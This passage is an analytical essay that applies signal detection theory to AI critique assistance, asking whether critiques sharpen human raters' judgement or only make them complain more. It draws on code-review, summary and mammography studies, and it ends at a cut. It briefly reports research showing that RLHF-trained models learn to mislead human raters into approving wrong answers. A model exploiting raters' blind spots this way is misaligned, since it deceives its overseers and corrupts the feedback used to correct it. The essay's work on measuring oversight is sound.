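# Does AI critique help human raters tell flawed work from sound work, or only make them complain more?

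## Why a higher catch rate does not show better judgement

In critique assistance, a language model called the critic reads an AI system's answer and writes a critique that points out one or more supposed flaws. A human rater reads the answer and the critique together and decides what, if anything, is wrong with the answer. Raters who work this way report more flaws than raters who work alone, both in summaries of texts and in computer code. The critique may have improved their judgement, or it may only have made them readier to complain about sound and flawed work alike. A count of the flaws they found can't distinguish these explanations, because either would raise it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, can distinguish them if researchers have also counted the complaints about sound work.

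### Human ratings and what they miss

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that developers train language models on human ratings because people can usually judge an answer faster and more easily than they can write an ideal one. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters score or compare a model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, and adjust the original model until the reward model predicts high scores for its answers. An answer's correctness affects this training only through the raters' opinion of it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses, so the original model is not penalised for errors that nobody notices.

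Raters miss many flaws. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and gave students ten minutes to judge a program. In one of their two question-answering set-ups, the readers approved 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. (Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but in terms of finding flaws, approving a wrong answer is a miss.) Short deadlines explain only some of the misses. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues hired had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each item, and they still overlooked bugs. This was mainly because they wrote few comments, and secondarily because they did not know the particular software libraries or the bugs were hard. Expectations also affect what raters look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review,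 more than a third of the reviewers changed what they looked for when code was labelled as AI-written, and reviewers who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors in that code.

Critique assistance is one response to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) report that assisted raters found about 50% more flaws in summaries. Their case for critique assistance rests on the assumption that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. That is plausible for a real bug, but when a critic makes a false complaint, about a problem that is not there, the rater must establish that the passage is fine. Critics do produce such complaints. Saunders and colleagues made their critic write a critique even of a perfect answer, though they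 could use separate scores to decide when to ask for a critique and which critiques to keep. In the set-up of McAleese and colleagues, the critic's comments were already in the rater's form, so a false complaint was submitted unless the rater deleted it.

Experimenters plant flaws in the work because they can only measure how much raters miss if they know what flaws it contains. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into model-written code and to record an explanation of each. Unedited answers were less useful because many contain no severe flaw, and when one does, the people checking a critique may overlook it just as the critic did. Planted flaws in prose can be very small. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a manuscript that reports a 2.25-fold speed-up in its results but, after tampering, a 2.5-fold speed-up in its abstract.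 In another manuscript, a statement that the training and test data do not overlap is changed to say that they are the same.

A test of judgement needs sound work as well as flawed work, because if every item contains a planted flaw, a rater can get full marks by calling everything flawed without reading it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight needs both flawed solutions with the errors marked and solutions that experts have verified as correct.

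### Four outcomes

Suppose each item is either flawed or clean, where clean means known to contain no flaw of the kind raters are looking for. The rater either reports a flaw or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Rater reports a flaw | Rater reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed item | Hit | Miss |
| Clean item | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H, or catch rate, is the share of flawed items that the rater reports. The false alarm rate F is the share of clean items that the rater reports. These two numbers give everything in the table, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F. Measuring judgement requires both. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) imagines a person who studies 25 faces, is tested on only those 25, and calls every one familiar. The score is perfect, but someone with total amnesia could get the same score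 by calling every face familiar. Wixted adds that testing people on only one kind of item is still a surprisingly common mistake.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying this scheme to people who check AI outputs, to separate their ability to detect errors from their tendency to report them.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In the simplest version of the theory, every item gives the rater an impression of how wrong it looks, and these impressions lie on a single scale. Clean items vary, since correct code can be ugly and an accurate summary can sound odd. Flawed items also vary, but they look worse on average. The impressions from clean items follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and those from flawed items follow another of equal width, centred higher on the scale. The rater complains about any item that looks worse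 than a cut-off on this scale.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 flawed and clean items look the same to the rater. (In medicine and machine learning "sensitivity" often means the hit rate, which is a different thing.) The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the point midway between the two centres. A positive c means that the rater demands a lot of evidence before complaining, a negative c that the rater complains readily, which is to say has a loose criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

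d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations above the centre. Half of the area lies below the centre, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

A hypothetical rater working alone catches 50% of flawed items and flags 16% of clean ones. This gives d′ = 0 − (−1) = 1 and c = −(0 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so the rater is cautious and modestly able to tell flawed items from clean ones. With a critic's help, the rater's catch rate rises to 84%.

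A rater's catch rate might rise from 50% to 84% with AI critique. If false alarms have also risen, from 16% to 50%, sensitivity is unchanged (d′ = 1 − 0 = 1), while the criterion c has dropped to −0.5, which indicates a greater readiness to complain. The rater tells flawed work from sound work no better than before, and could have reached the same catch rate without help by complaining more. If false alarms have stayed at 16%, sensitivity has doubled (d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2). An experiment that reported only the catch rate would look the same in both cases. Mixed results are also possible, and probably more common. With false alarms at 30%, d′ is about 1.5 and c about −0.2, so the rater has become both more discerning and readier to complain.

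In the case where sensitivity doubles, c falls from 0.5 to 0, although the rater flags clean items exactly as often as before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when the curves draw apart. A fall in c alone is therefore weak evidence that a rater has begun to complain about sound work, which the false alarm rate measures directly.

Research on human inspectors shows the problem with confusing sensitivity (how well someone tells faulty items from sound ones) with criterion (how much evidence they need before calling an item faulty). Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items late in a shift. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because their criterion has changed, so remedies for falling sensitivity would not work. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make a similar criticism of laboratory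 studies in which people watch for rare targets and catch fewer over time. Lower sensitivity would produce more false alarms and a stricter criterion would produce fewer, but when false alarms are already rare, the data cannot show which change has occurred.

There is also direct evidence that AI help can shift the criterion (c) while leaving sensitivity (d′) roughly unchanged. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with no help and some with advice from a language model that was right 70% of the time. All three designs in which the AI gave a recommendation lowered c, by between 0.19 and 0.34, while interface design had no significant effect on d′. Participants who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation kept a criterion close to that of people working alone. Finding themes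 in word puzzles differs from finding bugs, and with five groups and twenty trials per person, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity. Still, this is the pattern to worry about, because a critique contains only complaints and would presumably push people harder in one direction than a recommendation that can go either way.

The shift can be much larger when AI models do the judging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, each in a correct version and a version with a planted error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the accompanying text claimed to have checked the recommendation. The models caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, but as the text described more detailed checking, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting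 96%.

A loose criterion can be appropriate. If flaws are common and missing one is very harmful, raters should readily call work flawed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the optimal criterion, which depends on how common flaws are and how harmful each kind of error is. But telling raters to be stricter might make them complain more readily without any AI critic.

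### Why precision is no substitute

Precision, the share of filed complaints that are valid, is not a reliable substitute for a missing false alarm rate. McAleese and colleagues use it when they compare a critic's trade-off between real and spurious complaints to the one between recall (the catch rate) and precision. However, even indiscriminate complaining may produce high precision if there was little sound work to complain about.

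If p is the share of items that are flawed, and the rater files one complaint per flagged item, valid whenever the item is flawed, then precision is pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]. Applied to the rater of the worked example, the formula gives these figures:

| | H | F | d′ | Precision, 90% of items flawed | Precision, 50% flawed | Precision, 10% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50% | 16% | 1 | 97% | 76% | 26% |
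| With help, looser criterion only | 84% | 50% | 1 | 94% | 63% | 16% |
| With help, higher sensitivity | 84% | 16% | 2 | 98% | 84% | 37% |

Precision is a poor guide to a rater's judgement unless the mix of flawed and sound items is known. In a set where nine items in ten are flawed, the rater who condemns half of all sound work still has a precision of 94%, only slightly below that of the far more discerning rater. In a set where one item in ten is flawed, the discerning rater's precision falls to 37% with no change in behaviour. Experimenters who plant flaws tend to produce sets with many flawed items. If every item is flawed, precision in this sense is 100% whatever the rater does, and the false alarm rate cannot be calculated. Precision is informative when the mix stays fixed, since down each column of the table it falls when only the criterion loosens and rises when sensitivity improves.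 Anyone who knows the mix and the catch rate can also use precision to work out the false alarm rate.

### Where the model fits badly

The model suits a rater who gives one verdict per item, but reviewers of code and summaries mostly write down whatever problems they find. A reviewer may report only one of an answer's four flaws, or may reject a flawed answer because of a false complaint and miss the real flaw, which counts as a hit if only the verdict is scored. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by checking whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation violated (98% did), but Recchia and colleagues observe that oversight researchers have focused far less on such checks than on verdicts. Nitpicks, which are true complaints too minor to matter, don't fit neatly into any of the model's four cells.

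False alarm rates are harder to measure, because free-form review has no fixed number of occasions on which a reviewer could raise a false complaint. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the person a set number of true and unsupported statements to check, so each true statement is one chance for a false alarm. The chances in a page of code can't be counted, and longer code has more of them. In the change-detection model in *Modelling Visual Change Detection and Identification under Free Viewing Conditions*, an observer who monitors several places independently gives a correct rejection only if every place stays below the cut-off. If each place carries a 2% risk of a false complaint, an item with eight such places draws at least one about 15% of the time, and an item with twenty about 33%, even though the reviewer applies the same standard of evidence to both.

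The assumption of equally wide curves is doubtful too, because planted flaws differ so much in how visible they are. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of experts checking an AI judge of teaching videos, the experts detected 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Mixing errors of different sizes probably spreads the flawed items more widely than the clean ones. When the widths differ, d′ changes with the criterion, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that one cannot tell from yes-or-no verdicts whether this has happened. A small difference in d′ between assisted and unassisted raters is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, though a doubling on the same items with and without help is much harder to attribute to a change in criterion.

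## Three ways a critique can raise the catch rate

When a rater works with a critic, both examine the item before the rater records a verdict. A d′ calculated from assisted verdicts therefore describes the pair, and it can rise even if the rater has become no better at telling flawed work from sound work. Whether assistance improves sensitivity or only loosens the criterion therefore depends on whether we mean the rater's sensitivity or the pair's.

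Suppose the rater is reviewing a short program that adds up a list of numbers, and the critic says the loop stops before the last number. A critique like this could lead the rater to report more flaws in three ways.

In *general loosening*, the rater becomes more willing to complain about any program. After reading a series of critiques, the rater may believe that most of the code is bad or that the experimenters want complaints. The rater then rejects programs on weaker suspicion, including programs the critic didn't criticize.

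Under *selective loosening*, the rater becomes readier to reject a program, but only where the critic has flagged a problem. The critique counts against the program even though the rater examines the code no more closely. For example, the rater now rejects a flagged loop that looked slightly odd but would have passed without the critique.

*Checking* depends on the content of the critique, and it improves the rater's judgment of the item. The critique directs the rater to the loop and describes what would be wrong there, so the rater can trace the program by hand on a list of two numbers and see whether it adds the second. If the loop turns out to be fine, the rater drops the complaint.

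### Whose sensitivity?

Human-factors researchers studied this problem with alarms in 1985, when Sorkin and Woods analysed systems that pair an automatic detector with a human monitor, and Robinson and Sorkin proposed a "contingent criterion" model of how the monitor should respond. Douer and Meyer (2019) restate the model's main idea in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. A person with a reliable alarm should use a lower cut-off when it sounds and a higher one when it is silent, because a fault is more probable in the first case and less probable in the second. In selective loosening, the rater follows half of this advice, lowering the cut-off for items that the critic flags (those it writes a critique of) and leaving it unchanged for the rest.

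Take again the rater with d′ = 1 and c = 0.5, who alone reports 50% of flawed items and 16% of clean ones. On items that the critic flags, this rater drops to c = −0.5 and reports 84% of the flawed and 50% of the clean. The critic flags 80% of flawed items and 30% of clean ones. The final verdicts then have these rates:

H = 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.50 ≈ 0.77

F = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.16 ≈ 0.26

Together they give a d′ of about 1.39. Sorting the same verdicts by whether the critic flagged the item gives a different impression:

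| | Flawed items reported | Clean items reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 50% | 16% | 1.00 |
| Assisted rater, items the critic flags | 84% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Assisted rater, items the critic passes | 50% | 16% | 1.00 |
| Assisted rater, all items | 77% | 26% | 1.39 |
| Critic alone, each flag taken as a verdict | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |

The rater's own sensitivity is 1 throughout. The rater and critic together have a higher sensitivity because flawed items land more often in the group where the rater applies the looser criterion. This is a real gain for anyone who only wants good verdicts, since a rater who reached a 77% catch rate by loosening the criterion for every item would have to flag 40% of clean items. It is much less of a gain for anyone who uses the rater to check the critic, because the critic's flags alone would have done almost as well.

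The two judges could do better if they combined their information well. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the ceiling for two detectors whose errors are independent:

d′max = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

For this rater and this critic it is about 1.69. To reach it, the critic would have to pass on how suspicious each item looked, and a bare flag loses that information. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best that a person can do with a yes-or-no aid over a range of sensitivities, and fitted the results with the formula √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3d′₁d′₂), which puts the limit here at about 1.57. (A written critique can carry more than a flag does, but only for a rater who uses its content.)

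The rater in the example also falls short of that limit, mainly because the two cut-offs are too close together. They are 1 apart, and the best distance for this critic is about 2.2. If half the items are flawed and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best settings are c = −0.98 on flagged items and c = 1.25 on the others. The team would then catch 79% of flaws and raise false alarms on 23% of sound items, for a d′ of 1.53. So a rater can hurt the team's performance by giving the critic too little weight as well as too much.

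People often give a good aid too little weight. In most of the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also starts from the observation that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar reluctance in ten data sets covering more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. Following Langer and colleagues, Berger and colleagues treat the choice to adopt the AI's answer as a separate detection task, in which people try to detect correct advice. The two rates correspond to a d′ of only about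 0.4. This sensitivity to correct advice is distinct from the rater's and the team's sensitivity to flaws in the work, and it matters most of the three when a critic mixes real complaints with false ones.

A critic that knows nothing shows how far the catch rate can mislead. Suppose it flags 55% of flawed items and 55% of clean ones, and the rater responds to its flags just as before:

H = 0.55 × 0.84 + 0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 0.69

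F = 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.16 ≈ 0.35

The catch rate has risen from 50% to 69%, while d′ has fallen from 1 to about 0.88. In effect, the rater now applies one of two standards of evidence to each item by coin toss, which adds noise to the verdicts. Loosening the standard for every item would have been better, since it gives the same 69% catch rate with false alarms at 30% and d′ still at 1.

This could not happen to a rater who used the critic optimally. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a person who uses an aid optimally is at least as sensitive with it as without it, because the best response to an uninformative aid is to ignore it. But people often respond to uninformative aids anyway. Meyer and Kuchar describe two studies of a simulated production task in which participants kept responding to a red or green warning light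 even when it had no relation to the state of the system.

### When rater and critic miss the same flaws

All these figures depend on the assumption that the rater and critic err independently among flawed items and among clean ones, which is what allows us to multiply 0.80 by 0.84. This means the flawed items the critic misses must look just as bad to the rater as those it flags, and the clean items it wrongly flags must look no worse than other clean items.

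The independence assumption is probably false for most reviews, because a subtle bug is hard for both the critic and the rater to catch. Suppose half the flaws are obvious and half are subtle. The critic flags all the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones, which still averages 80%. The rater reports 70% of the obvious flaws and 30% of the subtle ones under the strict criterion, and 94% and 74% under the loose one, so the averages are again 50% and 84%. The team now catches 75% of flaws instead of 77%. With false alarms unchanged, its d′ is 1.32, which is lower than the critic's own. Meyer and Kuchar point out that people and their aids often receive correlated information, so estimates that assume independence are too high. The opposite is also possible. A critic that knows a software library well might catch the misuse of a function that the rater has never seen, while the rater notices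 that the program solves the wrong problem.

If the critic mostly flags flaws that raters also find easy, raters can show a higher d′ on flagged items than on the others even if they checked nothing. Aided raters should therefore be compared with unaided raters on the same items. The unaided raters' verdicts can also be used to test directly whether the critic and the raters catch flaws independently, by comparing how often those raters catch the flaws the critic flags with how often they catch the flaws it misses.

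### What would separate the mechanisms

Checking can produce the same catch rate as selective loosening. Suppose the content of the critiques raises the rater's d′ from 1 to 2 on flagged items, so the rater reports 84% of the flawed ones and 16% of the clean ones. On unflagged items the rater performs as before. The catch rate is again 77%, but the false alarm rate stays at 16% and the team's d′ is about 1.75. This is above the ceiling of 1.69, which applies only if each judge's own information stays the same. If the errors are close to independent, an observed team d′ above the ceiling would therefore be good evidence of checking.

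An experiment can tell the mechanisms apart without so large an effect, because each would produce a different pattern of results across kinds of item. The table shows the predicted patterns relative to the same rater working alone. A false critique contains only false complaints. A sham critique is one that the experimenters attach at random, regardless of whether the item is flawed.

| | Clean items overall | Clean items with a false critique | Items on which the critic is silent | Sham critiques |
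|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loosening | More false alarms | More false alarms, as on any other clean item | More reports, on flawed and clean items alike | More reports on all items, with or without a sham; d′ unchanged |
| Selective loosening | More false alarms, all of them on flagged items | Many more false alarms | No change, or fewer reports if silence reassures the rater | More reports only on items with a sham; team d′ below the rater's own |
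| Checking | No increase | Little or no increase | No change | No gain in catch rate; some time lost |

Of the three mechanisms, only general loosening would make raters complain more about items the critic doesn't comment on. An average over all items can't show whether this happened. Benk and Miller found that AI recommendations lowered the criterion, c, but they report c over all trials together, so either kind of loosening could explain the drop. People who received recommendations, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the training and test trials, while people working alone did not. Prior knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. Because the criterion can shift with experience, a study of critiques should examine the items without comments both early and late in the session.

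Silent items are not a perfect control, however. A rater who trusts the critic may take its silence to mean the work is sound and read less carefully, which could hide a general increase in willingness to complain. Scrutiny can also carry over from one item to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came directly after one where the agent had visibly failed. When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a critique of one program could make a rater more careful with the next, even if the critic has no complaint about it.

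Clean items with a false critique help distinguish selective loosening from checking. In the examples above, the rater who treats the critique as a vote reports half of them, and the rater who checks reports 16%. Calculating a separate d′ for the cases where the aid was right and the cases where it was wrong can mislead. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that d′ was highest with correct computer prompts, lower with none, and lowest with incorrect ones. Selective loosening alone would give the same order, without any change in people's judgement, if a correct prompt means a mark on a cancer and no mark on a healthy scan. For the rater who treats the critique as a vote, the correct cases pair 84% hits with 16% false alarms, for a d′ of 2, and the incorrect cases pair 50% with 50%, for a d′ of 0, even though the rater's own sensitivity is 1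 in both.

Checking also requires a complaint the rater can settle. "The loop stops one element early" is easy to test, whereas "this may fail under heavy load" could take a day. When raters can't settle a complaint, they may count the lingering doubt against the work, which turns checking into loosening. Chen and colleagues saw something like this in language models that audited restaurant recommendations. The reason given in about 60% of the false alarms was that a piece of evidence couldn't be connected with the restaurant it described. Labelling each review with its restaurant's name removed this reason and cut false alarms sharply, although the susceptible models still rejected some correct recommendations. People may behave differently, but it would be easy to try a similar remedy with them by having the critic quote the exact line it objects to.

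There is some evidence that people search better when they are shown where to look. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment by Murrell (1977) in which participants searched for a slightly longer line among sixteen, arranged in four groups. Some cues indicated only that a longer line was probably present, while others also indicated its group. Participants used both kinds but benefited only from cues that gave a location, as critiques usually do. However, across sixteen conditions and some 50,000 further decisions, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in how well people told good advice from bad when the AI also explained itself. Many of those explanations were highlighted words or similar examples, which show what influenced the AI but make no claim that the reader could test. A rater can test a specific complaint about a line of code, so I don't take this result as strong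 evidence against checking.

### Sham critiques as a control

False critiques from a real critic are an imperfect test because they are not placed at random. The critic may flag sound code that is ugly or unusual, and unaided raters might have rejected that code too. To avoid this problem, experimenters could make sham critiques by taking a complaint about one program and changing the variable names to fit another, then choose at random which programs receive one. A sham contains no information about whether the program is flawed, so any difference in how raters judge those programs is an effect of receiving a critique.

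If raters loosen selectively, the result should resemble the example of the critic that flags 55% of everything, with more catches and a lower d′. Raters who check would look into the complaint, find nothing and move on. They would catch the planted flaws no more often than before, and perhaps less often if the sham took time they needed for the real flaw. General loosening would affect items with and without a sham equally.

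A critique might also make people look harder. Meyer and Kuchar report that an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) found signs of this. Participants' ability to discriminate seemed to depend on whether an alert was present, perhaps because they examined the situation more carefully when it was. When this happens, the person's judgement improves, but not because of the warning's content. A sham critique would produce the same extra care, so if raters tell flawed from clean items better with shams than with no critique, the difference measures the effect of that care. Any further gain from genuine critiques comes from their content.

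Another version keeps the critic's real flag but replaces the text, so raters know which items the critic objected to but get a useless reason. If the gain came from selective loosening, raters should do as well as with the real critiques, because they were only ever using the flag. If it came from checking, most of the gain should vanish. Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, one of those whose data Berger and colleagues reanalysed, included a condition of this kind. Participants saw the machine's real prediction with a random heatmap, which was highlighting unrelated to the reasons for the prediction. An equivalent for code review would pair the critic's real flag with a complaint about the wrong line.

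Sham critiques have to be plausible, or raters will learn to ignore all critiques. If shams and genuine critiques are mixed in one session, each sham makes the critic seem less accurate, so a sensible rater would give its critiques less weight. Showing the two kinds to separate groups of raters avoids this but requires a larger study.

The order of the conditions also needs care. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of people identifying targets with an automated aid, participants were 70% accurate in one block without the aid and 84% in another. With the aid they were 81% or 82% accurate, depending on which version they had. The aid seems to add 11 or 12 points when compared with the weaker unaided block, but to subtract two or three when compared with the stronger one. If raters always review alone first and with critiques afterwards, improvement from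 practice can easily be mistaken for an effect of the critiques.

### Mammography, where both rates are available

Both outcomes have occurred in breast cancer screening. Between 1998 and 2002, seven American facilities adopted an early computer-aided detection system that marked suspicious areas on the scan, with nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. Their catch rate went from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be chance, and their false alarm rate went from 9.8% to 12.8%. That makes d′ about 2.15 before and 2.13 after, so on these figures the radiologists had only become more willing to call women back. For a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a catch rate of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, with a false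 alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups. Here d′ is about 3.03 with AI support and 2.81 without it, a difference that a looser criterion can't explain. But the improvement belongs to the screening arrangement as a whole. In the comparison group two radiologists read every scan, whereas in the other group the AI marked suspicious areas and also helped to determine whether one radiologist or two would read the scan. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the AI's marks helped an individual radiologist judge a scan better, or by how much.

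## Text summaries: more planted flaws found, and more invalid complaints

The mammography studies counted both the cancers that radiologists caught and the healthy women they called back, which is enough to calculate d′. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested critique assistance on text summaries. They measured how often raters caught a planted flaw, but nobody had certified any of the summaries as clean, so there is no false alarm rate. They did report how many complaints about flawed summaries were valid, which also gives the number of invalid ones. These counts suggest that assisted raters judged slightly better and complained much more readily, though the improvement in judgement is too small to distinguish from chance.

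### How the experiment worked

The raters judged topic-based summaries, which are short answers to questions about one aspect of a passage, such as a character's disappearance in a story. The passages were stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Saunders and colleagues chose passages longer than those in the critic's training data because they wanted assistance to have a larger effect.

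Each question had three answers. The language model that served as the critic wrote one. A person wrote an honest answer and a misleading one, which contained a flaw meant to be serious but slow to find, and noted what the flaw was. In one story, for instance, soldiers came for a girl's father, but the misleading answer said they came for her mother. Other flaws were cruder. In two of the ten examples printed with the paper, the misleading answer was "No answer", although the passage answered the question.

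Six raters worked on each question, one for each combination of answer and condition (with or without the critic), and none had seen the passage before. With no time limit, they had to write as many different complaints as they could think of, grade the severity of each, and rate the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. These instructions encouraged all raters to report even doubtful flaws, so the unassisted raters probably complained more than people normally would.

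Assisted raters also saw a critique made up of as many as eight complaints. Each came with a helpfulness score, which was the model's own estimate of how likely a rater was to find that complaint valid and helpful. Clicking a button copied a complaint into the rater's form, where the rater could edit it or leave it as it was. Raters edited only 15.3% of the complaints they copied. (In an earlier trial, a critique of four complaints added fewer to the number that raters filed than a critique of eight did.)

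### More complaints about every kind of answer

Raters complained about 54% of the model's answers without assistance and 78% with it. The average rating of those answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Assisted raters also made more complaints about both kinds of human answer, including the honest ones. Complaints increased at every level of severity, but minor ones increased most. More of the additional complaints were about omissions than inaccuracies.

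OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), reports that raters with critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries. That figure counts complaints, and Saunders and colleagues checked whether complaints were valid only for the misleading answers, so nobody knows how many of the extra complaints about the model's answers were valid. The lower ratings don't settle this, since raters who complain more about everything would also give lower ratings.

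The source of the complaints is more informative. Assisted raters copied roughly one complaint per answer from the critic, out of a possible eight, so they evidently weren't accepting everything it offered. That is about as many as unassisted raters found in total. Since assisted raters filed only about 50% more complaints overall, they must have written fewer of their own. If the critic had made them readier to complain in general, they would probably have written more. This counts somewhat against that explanation, but a rater who had already noticed a flaw might have copied the critic's complaint to save typing. A better test would compare the two groups on answers the critic didn't criticize, but there were none, because the model had to produce complaints about every answer.

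The time raters spent is equally ambiguous evidence. Assisted raters took only slightly longer, and each additional complaint was associated with about one additional minute of work. A minute may be enough to check a complaint that names the exact sentence at fault, but a rater who read the complaint, found it plausible and filled in its severity without checking it would probably take about as long.

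### The check on planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues worried that raters who see many suggestions might sometimes accept invalid ones. They asked the people who had written the misleading answers to check whether each rater had found the planted flaw, and to judge whether each of the other complaints was valid.

The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the paper's figures and don't appear in the paper itself. The total number of complaints is the number of valid complaints divided by the share that were valid, and the number of invalid complaints is the total minus the valid ones. The ± figures are one standard error.

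| Complaints about misleading answers | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of complaints judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel complaints per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| All complaints per answer (derived) | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Invalid complaints per answer (derived) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

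The catch rate really did rise, from 27% to 45%, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. That is a relative increase of two-thirds, larger than the 50% that Saunders and colleagues give in their introduction. But invalid complaints also grew, by about 71%, compared with 55% for valid ones. Assisted raters filed about 0.50 more complaints per answer, of which 0.34 were valid and 0.16 were not, so about 68% of the extra complaints were valid.

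Two valid complaints can describe the same flaw, however. Raters in the assisted condition made 0.96 valid complaints per answer, but the planted flaws they found and their valid, novel complaints together account for only about 0.69 of these. Some of the rest were probably duplicates. The increase in novel complaints, from 0.18 to 0.24, is smaller than its standard error, so the good evidence that assistance helped raters find more flaws comes from the planted ones.

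One published example may show both effects. A misleading answer about the film-maker Andrew Birkin included the claim that he was reckless "before he moved into a silver bus", and the bus was the planted flaw. The unassisted rater wrote only that the answer misconstrued certain details of the text. The assisted rater copied the critic's complaint that the text mentions no such move, and also complained that the text doesn't discuss Birkin's creative capacity. But the honest answer contained the same sentence about his creative capacity, and its unassisted rater gave it 7 out of 7. Either that rater missed a flaw, or the assisted rater's second complaint was invalid.

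### Steady precision, and why it settles little

The best evidence that critiques improved raters' judgement is that raters caught more of the planted flaws while the share of their complaints that were valid hardly changed. If the critiques had only made raters more willing to complain, that share should have fallen, because all the complaints concern the same set of misleading answers, so the mix of flawed and sound work was fixed.

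It is harder to say how far precision should have fallen, because that depends on the false alarm rate. Radiology has a similar problem when readers or software can mark any number of places on a scan. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, a study of software that looks for brain lesions, distinguishes the average number of false marks per healthy person from the share of healthy people with any false mark. The second measure is a false alarm rate in the sense of signal detection theory. Saunders and colleagues' data give something like the first.

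A rough conversion is possible if invalid complaints land on answers independently and at a constant average rate, which is to say that they follow a Poisson distribution. If there are m invalid complaints per answer on average, a share e^(−m) of answers will have none, so

F = 1 − e^(−m)

With 0.23 invalid complaints per answer, F is 20.5%, and with 0.39 it is 32%. Taking these as false alarm rates and the planted flaws found as catch rates gives:

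| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 27% | 20.5% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Assisted | 45% | 32% | 0.33 | 0.29 |

This conversion is only an illustration, and Saunders and colleagues did no such analysis. On these figures, both explanations are partly right, since sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.12 and the criterion (c) loosened by 0.43. The uncertainty in the two catch rates alone gives a standard error of about 0.20 for the gain in d′, which could easily be zero, but only about 0.10 for the change in c.

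The conversion also shows why steady precision is weaker evidence than it looks. If d′ had stayed at 0.21 and the raters had reached a 45% catch rate purely by complaining more, the false alarm rate would have been about 37%, which corresponds to 0.46 invalid complaints per answer. With 0.96 valid complaints per answer, 68% of complaints would have been valid, compared with the 71% observed. Standard errors of 5 points suggest that each condition had only about 80 to 100 misleading answers, and so perhaps 70 to 130 complaints. That leaves each valid share uncertain by 4 or 5 points, which is too much to distinguish 71% from 68%.

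### How much the conversion can bear

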